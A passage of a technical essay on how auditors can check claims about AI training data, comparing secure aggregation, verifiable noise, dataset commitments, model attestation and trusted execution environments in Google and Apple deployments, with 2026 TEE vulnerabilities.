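The check uses the contributors' keys, so it also shows whose reports are in the sum. A developer that leaves out the clinics can't hide this from an auditor who knows which keys belong to clinics. But fake contributors can sign reports too, so a valid signature is useful only if the directory correctly lists which keys belong to real contributors.

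### Proving that the noise is only noise

A server or other organisation that adds the noise can choose noise that favours it. Suppose 30 contributors hold a hazardous dataset and the auditor treats any total above 20 as a finding. With honest noise, the total exceeds 20 about 84% of the time. If the developer controls the noise and also secretly subtracts 20, this falls to 16%. Biswas and Cormode point out that differential privacy gives such a developer an excellent excuse, because it can attribute any discrepancy to the noise and can't reveal the noise without removing the privacy protection.

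Noise can cause disputes even when it is added honestly. In 2021 the state of Alabama sued over the use of differential privacy in the US census, citing the inaccuracies it introduced.

Biswas and Cormode's method produces noise that the publisher can't choose and the auditor can't see:

1. The publisher picks a long list of secret bits, publishes a commitment to each, and proves that each is 0 or 1.
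2. The publisher and the auditor toss a public coin for every bit. To keep the tosses fair, each commits to a random number before either reveals one, and the sum decides the result.
3. Wherever the coin shows 1, the publisher flips the secret bit.
4. The publisher counts the ones in the new list and adds the count to the exact total.
5. The auditor adjusts the commitments to match the flips, multiplies them with those of the contributors, and checks the product against the published total.

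The publisher can't bias the noise, because it fixed the secret bits before the coins were flipped. The auditor sees the coins but not the secret bits, so it can't work out the exact noise and subtract it. The noise averages half the number of bits, and the auditor subtracts that average from the total at the end.

The number of ones among m fair coins has a standard deviation of √m/2, so 400 coins would give the usual noise of 10. However, the paper's privacy formula,

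ε = 10 · √(ln(2/δ)/m),

requires about 5,200 coins for an ε of 0.53 at a δ of one in a million, and the standard deviation is then 36. Much of this increase comes from a wide safety margin in the formula. The noise from 400 coins is already very close to a normal distribution, for which a standard deviation of 10 is enough.

With a million contributors and 262,144 coins, creating the proofs took 6.6 seconds, checking them 6.7 seconds and tossing the coins 5 seconds, not counting network delays. The time is proportional to the number of coins, so 5,200 coins would take under half a second. Checking contributors' reports in a way a corrupt server can't manipulate was about ten times slower than the checks in Prio and Poplar. Biswas and Cormode also prove that any such method must rely on a problem that nobody can feasibly solve, as the commitments here do. If the publisher and the auditor both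 had unlimited computing power, no method could both stop the publisher from cheating and keep the auditor from learning too much.

An auditor doesn't need this proof when only contributors add noise, because their commitments already determine the total. The contributors' association from the previous section could use this kind of proof to show that it added the right amount of noise, but it still couldn't prove that it kept the noise secret from the developer.

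### Do the answers describe the data that trained the model?

A correct sum of truthful answers can still be about the wrong data. A clinic could answer for one folder and train on another. A developer could also train on a medical dataset that it bought elsewhere, which no contributor would report. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about software that fetches data from the web. Cryptography or secure hardware can show that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that the report is accurate.

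A commitment to the whole dataset ties a contributor to one version of it. *HOLMES* (Chang, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2023) uses this for organisations that train a model together without showing each other their data. The organisations load their datasets into the system before anyone reveals the tests, so nobody can adjust their data to pass. Each organisation then proves facts about its own data to all the others, such as that all ages are below 200 or that the mix of ages, sexes and incomes is close to a target. Another check confirms that the training uses the same data as the proofs.

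The guarantees hold even if all but one of the organisations collude. In the researchers' experiments, HOLMES was more than ten times faster than the alternatives they tried, because each proof involves only two parties. But the number of proofs grows quickly as more organisations take part. Twenty hospitals would need 380 for each set of tests, while 10,000 contributors would need nearly 100 million.

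HOLMES also gives up some of the privacy that a noisy total provides, because every test reveals whether a dataset passed, without added noise. If the test is "contains no medical records", a failure publicly reveals that the dataset contains them. Chang and colleagues advise organisations to refuse tests that may leak sensitive information, and leave measuring the privacy loss to future work.

### Evidence from the model itself

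A developer that holds the training data can let an auditor test the finished model. *Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2024) describes ways to verify claims such as "half the people in the data are women". In the method that needs less computation, the auditor trains 1,000 small models on data with various proportions of women. The auditor then trains a classifier to recognise the proportion from the numbers in a model's first layer, and applies it to the developer's model.

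The results depended heavily on the proportion. The researchers set the classifier to accept 5% of false claims. With census data, it accepted every true claim that the data contained no women or only women. When the true share was 50%, it accepted only 13% of true claims, even though any share from 40% to 60% counted as correct. The good result at zero may offer only limited reassurance to an auditor looking for medical records, because the test only had to distinguish zero from 10% or more, and a much smaller share of medical records could matter.

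A dishonest developer could also alter the first layer slightly and retrain the other layers to restore the model's accuracy. On a dataset of scientific citations, this fooled the classifier every time. Training the classifier on altered models stopped the attack on the citation data, but on census data the attack still succeeded up to 35% of the time. The paper counts the improved classifier as robust, which somewhat overstates this result.

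In the researchers' stronger method, two outside servers receive secret shares of the data. They check the claimed proportion, retrain the model on the shares and compare the result with the developer's model. If the developer had used extra data, the two models should differ. Checking the proportion required only about 0.01 gigabytes of traffic. Retraining required 18 to 35 minutes and 229 to 1,438 gigabytes of traffic, even for networks with only a few small layers.

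The servers must follow the protocol and must not collude. Duddu and colleagues explain that the developer can't be one of the servers, because the result is a single bit split between them, and a developer that knows its data fail the test could flip its share to turn the failure into a pass. To save money, Duddu and colleagues suggest using the classifier first and retraining only when a developer disputes a rejection or the auditor wants to spot-check an acceptance.

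This method also assumes that one party has all the data. In federated learning nobody does, so the contributors would have to send the shares themselves.

### Keeping a training run open to later audits

An auditor may not know what to ask until long after training. *Holding Secrets Accountable* (Lycklama, Viand and colleagues, 2024) describes Arc, a system built for this situation. Several servers train a model on secret-shared data and issue a short receipt that contains commitments to the data and the model. For an audit, the data owners supply their data again, and the servers check it against the receipt before calculating anything.

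The check treats a dataset as the coefficients of a polynomial. If the data are 3, 1 and 4, the polynomial is 3 + x + 4x². At a random point, say 10, its value modulo 101 is 9. If the owner later changes the 4 to a 5, the value becomes 8 and no longer matches the commitment. Two different polynomials of degree at most two can agree at no more than two points, so with realistically large numbers a changed dataset has almost no chance of passing. The check adds little overhead to training because the parties compare one value instead of the whole dataset.

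| Training task | Model parameters | Secure training | Added by Arc | Added by hashing the data instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting income | 3,000 | 119 seconds | 5 seconds | 9 minutes |
| Recognising digits | 431,000 | 123 minutes | 1.3 minutes | 2.9 hours |
| Recognising objects in photos | 3.9 million | 15 hours | 4.1 minutes | 9.8 hours |
| Answering questions about text | 85 million | 5.4 days | 11 minutes | 1.1 days |

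These figures are for three servers that follow the protocol and share a fast local network. Those in the last row are extrapolations. Arc also works with malicious servers if at least one server is honest, although the faster protocols need an honest majority. At least one of the parties that supply data or receive results must also be honest. If someone sabotages an audit, the other servers can identify who did it, so an owner can't secretly block a question it doesn't want answered.

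Lycklama and colleagues tested audits that trace a prediction to the training examples behind it or check whether a model treats similar people alike. The design allows any calculation on the original data, so an auditor could count medical records years later, with noise added to the result. The data owners would have to keep their data until then.

The secure training is the slow part. The model with 85 million parameters needed 5.4 days for a single pass over 2,500 examples, and AI companies train their main products on vastly more data. Methods that need less computation have a poor record. Duddu and colleagues cite attacks on "proof-of-learning", a method developers use to try to show which data they used without such heavy cryptography. To check whether the reported data are a large model's training data, an auditor therefore still needs direct access to the training process, or someone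 trustworthy who has it.

### What each claim needs

| What the auditor wants to say | What this needs beyond secure aggregation | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No contributor changed the total by much more than 1 | A range proof with every report | Contributors can lie within the range |
| The total is the sum of the reports | Public commitments or signatures that combine, with an independent directory of keys | Some contributors may be fake |
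| Only random noise separates the total from the exact count | Range limits on contributors' noise, and a proof of honest noise from anyone else who adds it | Whoever adds the noise may disclose it to the developer |
| Most answers are true | Commitments to the answers, then inspection of a random sample | A few liars can escape the sample |
| Contributors did not adjust their data to the question | Commitments to the datasets before anyone reveals the question, and a proof of each answer | The committed data may be wrongly labelled or may not be the training data |
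| The model learned from these data and no others | Secure training tied to the commitments, or retraining by independent servers | The cost limits both to small models |

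## Is secure hardware a better basis for trust than honest contributors?

Google has deployed both kinds of system and has recently been moving towards hardware. In 2023 it trained an Android feature with secure aggregation and noise shares from users' phones. By 2026 it was training models for its keyboard in trusted execution environments (TEEs). Apple has used secure aggregation between two servers for its photo statistics.

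### Noise shares on real phones

Smart Text Selection predicts which words an Android user wants to select and extends the selection to cover them. *Distributed differential privacy for federated learning* (Hartmann and Kairouz, 2023) describes how Google trained it. Each phone added a share of whole-number noise to its model updates and performance statistics, then sent them through secure aggregation. In tests, 12 bits per value were enough to match the accuracy of a trusted curator.

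The formal guarantee was very weak, with an ε "in the hundreds". Even an ε of 100 allows one contributor's data to change the probability of a result by a factor of more than 10^43. Google chose the noise to keep the model useful, and each round of training weakened the guarantee further. A single count can reach an ε of 0.53 with the same method, so the high ε here is not an argument against using secure aggregation for audits.

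Hartmann and Kairouz also measured privacy by experiment, using test phrases called canaries to see how much the trained models had memorised. Even a little noise cut memorisation by more than half. This result is more reassuring than the ε, but it covers only the kind of leak they tested for.

The guarantee also assumed that the server follows the protocol. Hartmann and Kairouz acknowledge that a malicious server might bypass the guarantee by tampering with the exchange of public keys or by adding enough fake phones that leave out their noise.

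### Checking a program on someone else's computer

A TEE encrypts a program's memory so that the people who run the computer can't read it. Each chip has its own cryptographic identity, which it uses to sign a fingerprint of the firmware, operating system and program it is running, a process called attestation. Anyone can compile the published source code and compare its fingerprint with the signed one.

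Van Overveldt and Ramage (2025), in *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics*, explain how Google uses attestation to protect data from its own staff. Applied to the medical-records question, the design would work like this:

1. The developer enters an access policy in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The policy names the permitted counting program, fixes ε and δ, and limits how often the program may use each report.
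2. A key service, which itself runs in TEEs, creates a public key for encrypting reports and a private key for decrypting them.
3. Cleo's device checks the key service's attestation and confirms that the log contains both the service's software and the policy. It then encrypts Cleo's answer, ties it to the policy and uploads it. Cleo can now go offline.
4. The counting program starts in another TEE and requests the private key. The key service releases the key only if the program's attestation matches the policy.
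5. The program limits each answer to 0 or 1, adds up the answers, and adds noise once, with a standard deviation of 10.
6. The key service records that the program has used these reports, and only then can the noisy total leave the TEE.

The log stops the developer from giving Cleo a lax policy that nobody else sees. The record in the last step stops the developer from repeating the count, which could otherwise average the noise down from 10 to 1 with 100 repetitions. A developer might try to erase the record by restarting the key service, but Cheu and colleagues explain that Google keeps the record and the keys in the same database, spread over several TEEs, so erasing the record would also destroy the keys.

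This design also works even if some contributors are fake. If Cleo is the only real person among 999 fakes, the program still adds all the noise, and Cleo's ε stays at 0.53. With ordinary noise shares, it would be about 22.

The program must protect every number it calculates from the data, though, including its own settings. Cheu and colleagues give the example of the cap on how many categories one upload may count towards, which Google's system sets at about the 83rd percentile. Suppose Cleo's upload names either one category or two, and an attacker adds 82 fake uploads that name one category and 17 that name two. Sorted by number of categories, Cleo's upload is the 83rd of 100, so the exact percentile would reveal how many categories it names. Google's system avoids this by estimating the percentile with differential privacy.

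Google first used the design to find new words for Gboard, its Android keyboard. In the previous system, each phone added its own noise, with an ε of 10 per day against a server that looked at individual reports. According to Van Overveldt and Ramage, the new system guarantees an ε of ln 3, about 1.1, per phone per week. It found 3,600 missing Indonesian words in two days.

### From model updates to encrypted training data

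*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google has since moved Gboard's model training into TEEs too. Phones used to send model updates, which Google protected with noise shares and secure aggregation, first the 2017 version and later Willow. Phones now encrypt the training data itself and upload it once, and programs in TEEs do all the training.

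| | Old system | TEE system |
|---|---|---|
| Phones that contributed to a Japanese model | 8.5 million in 38 days of training | 17.8 million in about 6 days of collection |
| Most rounds one phone could join, out of 5,000, for an English model | 8 | 3 |
| ρ of the English model in a live test | 0.641 | 0.215 |
| Time to train that model | 2 months | 3 weeks |

The old system reached fewer phones because each phone had to be available at the right moment and stay connected while it calculated. Of 35.5 million phones that were available at some point, 20.5 million never received any work and 6.5 million received some but never finished it.

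The privacy gain comes from collecting the data before training starts. The English model needed 5,000 rounds with 6,500 phones each, or 32.5 million contributions in total. With 11.8 million uploads already collected, the program could spread the contributions so that no phone took part more than three times, at widely spaced intervals. To guarantee the same ρ of 0.232, the old system would have needed nearly twice as much noise.

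In the live test, each version of the model ran on 3.5 million phones. Users typed about as fast and corrected about as many suggestions as before. At a δ of one in a million, the two values of ρ in the table convert to an ε of about 6.6 for the old model and 3.7 for the new one. Google used the improvement in this test for privacy and speed, though Daly and colleagues describe better accuracy as well as smaller privacy budgets.

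An audit that needs only one count would gain much less from a TEE, because it doesn't have thousands of rounds to schedule. Secure aggregation with noise shares large enough to cover 3,333 dropouts and 3,333 colluders adds noise with a standard deviation of 17, and a TEE would reduce that to 10. For a count of 1,200, the difference hardly matters.

The new system would also help an auditor, because its access policy contains the whole training program and outsiders can read it in the public log. In the old system, phone owners could inspect the software on their own devices with substantial effort, but they could not verify what Google's server did. Daly and colleagues say the change gives federated learning its first externally verifiable central differential privacy. Google can still supply settings and some data-processing steps at run time without publishing them, so someone has to read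 the program carefully to confirm that nothing supplied this way could weaken the guarantee.

In exchange, Google's servers now hold the training data in encrypted form. An attacker who breaks the hardware's protections gets what people typed, whereas one who broke into the server in the old system would have found masked model updates.

### Flaws found in 2026

Researchers have broken the protections of current TEEs repeatedly, and several of the attacks affect SEV-SNP, the AMD technology that Google's system uses.

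- In April, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed a flaw called Fabricked, which let a malicious host read and change protected memory and forge attestations. Tom's Hardware reports that the attack worked every time.
- *Mior* (2026) describes another software-only attack with similar effects. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers it along with a second attack that exposes data.
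- De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, attached a small device to a server's memory that makes the processor accept old data as current. On Intel's equivalent technology, they could also forge attestations.

Forged attestations are the most dangerous result for a design like Google's. If a developer could pass off any program as the approved one, the key service would give that program the keys to everyone's reports. Contributors wouldn't notice, because all the checks on their devices would still succeed.

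These attacks are hard to carry out. According to The Hacker News, Mior requires control of both the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and the BIOS, and researchers showed it only in a laboratory. Chip makers also issue fixes. AMD's firmware for Mior is dated 12 August, with a further update for server makers planned for December. Google's access policies can require a minimum version of AMD's firmware, so the key service can reject machines without the latest fixes. However, AMD does not plan to fix physical attacks, which it says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) are outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent.

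The requirements are reassuring for a cloud customer, since an outside intruder rarely controls a data centre's hardware. They are less reassuring for contributors who want protection from the developer, because a developer that runs its own servers controls the hypervisor, the BIOS and physical access to the machines.

Eichner and colleagues argue that the privacy claims hold as long as either the chip maker's guarantees hold or the rest of the platform is uncompromised. An attacker therefore needs both a flaw in the chip and a dishonest or hacked operator. But a contributor who assumes that the operator is dishonest can rely only on the chip, and their system is not designed to defend against physical attacks, side channels or processor flaws. Side channels are indirect clues, such as how long a program runs, which parts of memory it uses or how long its encrypted messages are.

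Some attacks don't require reading protected memory. In federated learning, *DIST-FL* shows that a server can return a TEE to an earlier saved state, repeat the aggregation without one contributor and compare the results. It proposes having several TEE servers keep a shared record that they can only add to. The servers also compare which reports they received, so that none of them can drop reports unnoticed. In tests with up to 3,400 contributors on 50 cloud machines, this matched the performance of a single TEE. Google's shared database serves the same purpose, as does Takagi and Hasegawa's method of having randomly chosen contributors audit the server.

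A cloud company or the auditor could host the TEE so that the developer has no access to the machine. But contributors would then need to know whose machine they are connected to, and attestation mainly shows which software is running. Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden and colleagues found that an attacker can divert an attested connection to a compromised machine without the user noticing, according to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026). They tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's system for processing WhatsApp messages, but it may not affect Google's design, in which phones check a signed encryption key instead of a live connection.

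### Apple's two servers

Apple began with the local model, which revealed only the strongest patterns. Its Photos app now combines noise added on the phone with secure aggregation. Apple's *Learning Iconic Scenes with Differential Privacy* describes the aim as learning which subjects people photograph at popular places, for example dogs near the Golden Gate Bridge.

If the user has opted in, the phone picks one combination of place and category at random from the user's photos. It writes this as a list of zeros with a single 1, flips some of the entries at random, and splits the list between two servers, which check and add up the reports as in Prio. The servers release their sums only for large enough groups of phones, which in Apple's case meant 150,000. Each server also adds its own noise, so the guarantee still holds if one of them is untrustworthy. Apple learned the frequencies of 4.5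 million combinations this way.

Individual reports stay private only if no single party holds both servers' keys. In *Production Multi-Party Computation Is Here*, Divvi Up describes its own service, which follows the same principle by having different organisations run the two servers. Divvi Up says real-world deployments of such techniques have been "vanishingly rare".

Apple does not use the approach for every feature. For Genmoji, which generates emoji from users' descriptions, Apple's *Understanding Aggregate Trends for Apple Intelligence Using Differential Privacy* describes only noise added on each phone. Hundreds of people must use a phrase before Apple can discover it.

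Sound cryptography doesn't help if the software on the device is faulty. In *Auditing Apple's DifferentialPrivacy.framework*, Chourasia, Bao and colleagues (2026) reverse-engineered the code in two versions of macOS, because Apple hasn't published it. They confirmed that Apple uses secure aggregation like Prio's, but found that in some configurations the device added no noise of its own, so anyone who obtained the logs could read the records before aggregation.

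Five of the nine mechanisms Chourasia and colleagues tested broke their differential privacy guarantees, which affected 68% of data collection in the newer version and 87% in the older one. All the mechanisms that used decimal noise failed. Computers store decimals with limited precision, so some noisy values can come only from certain true answers. Whole-number noise, as in the discrete Gaussian, avoids this particular problem. They also found iPhone logs that had leaked onto the internet and recovered website names and emoji use from them.

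### What each approach does better

A TEE can run almost any program, so it can find duplicates and unlisted topics, which sums alone can't reveal. It adds no more noise than a trusted curator would, and that noise doesn't depend on the honesty of other contributors. Outsiders can check the server's program if the developer publishes it.

All of this depends on the chip being secure. Cheu and colleagues assume that the chip maker and the operator do not collude, and their system doesn't yet prevent leaks through side channels. A single exploitable flaw could expose every contributor whose data the service can still decrypt. Google limits the exposure by having the key service delete old keys, but outsiders can't verify that it does so on time.

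Secure aggregation has no comparable single point of failure. It relies on the mathematics behind the encryption and on a limit on how many contributors collude. Contributors can state that limit in advance and add extra noise to cover it, but they can't put a number on the chance that someone will find a new flaw in a processor.

For a yes-or-no count, secure aggregation is probably the better basis for trust if an independent registry can verify the contributors. It is accurate enough, and it protects people even from a developer that owns the servers. If nobody can keep out fake contributors, a TEE hosted by someone other than the developer is likely to be safer, because fake contributors can't reduce its noise. If a question requires reading documents, secure hardware is nearly the only option unless contributors can process the documents on their own machines.

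### Does an attacker have to defeat both?

Google has also built a system that uses both. SafetyCore is an Android service that helps protect users from unwanted content, and its developers want to know how often its detection models are right without seeing what triggered them. Gascón and Raykova (2026) describe the design, which Google announced in May 2026, in *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation*. They expect researchers to keep finding side-channel flaws in TEEs, so they want a second layer of protection in case the hardware fails.

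Each phone sends one encrypted message, and small committees of phones help decrypt the noisy total, much as in Willow. The server does its part inside a TEE, which proves that the server is running the published protocol. No individual report is readable in the server's memory, even inside the TEE. The system is less flexible, since it can again compute only sums. Gascón and Raykova say they are looking for ways to support more kinds of calculation.

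To read Cleo's report directly, an attacker would have to break the TEE and get enough committee members to collude, but there are other ways to learn Cleo's answer. The table compares the three designs, assuming that contributors in the combined design encrypt their reports for both the key service and the committee.

| What goes wrong | TEE alone | Secure aggregation alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
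| The developer breaks into the TEE | It reads every answer | Not applicable | It finds encrypted reports |
| Too many committee members collude with the developer | Not applicable | They read individual reports | The TEE still keeps the reports from them |
| The developer adds 999 fakes around Cleo | Full noise still protects Cleo | Cleo's ε rises to about 22 | Full noise still protects Cleo, if the TEE adds it |
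| The developer breaks into the TEE and adds 999 fakes | It reads every answer | Cleo's ε rises to about 22 | The total can reveal Cleo's answer, unless someone outside the TEE adds enough noise |
| The software on Cleo's device leaks the answer | Cleo is exposed | Cleo is exposed | Cleo is exposed |

The fourth row is the main exception to the idea that both layers have to fail. If the program in the TEE adds the noise, a developer who has broken into the TEE can switch the noise off and fill the count with fake answers. Even if every committee member is honest, they will then help decrypt a total that is just Cleo's answer. An honest committee or an outside organisation could prevent this by adding the full noise before anyone decrypts the total.

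The layers also add less protection if one company controls both. Suppose each has a 5% chance of failing during an audit. If the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 0.25%. But a developer that hosts the TEE, chooses the committee and writes the contributors' software could cause both failures, so the chance that both fail might be close to 5%. The failures could be more independent if a cloud company hosted the TEE, the auditor recruited the committee and a contributors' association published the software.
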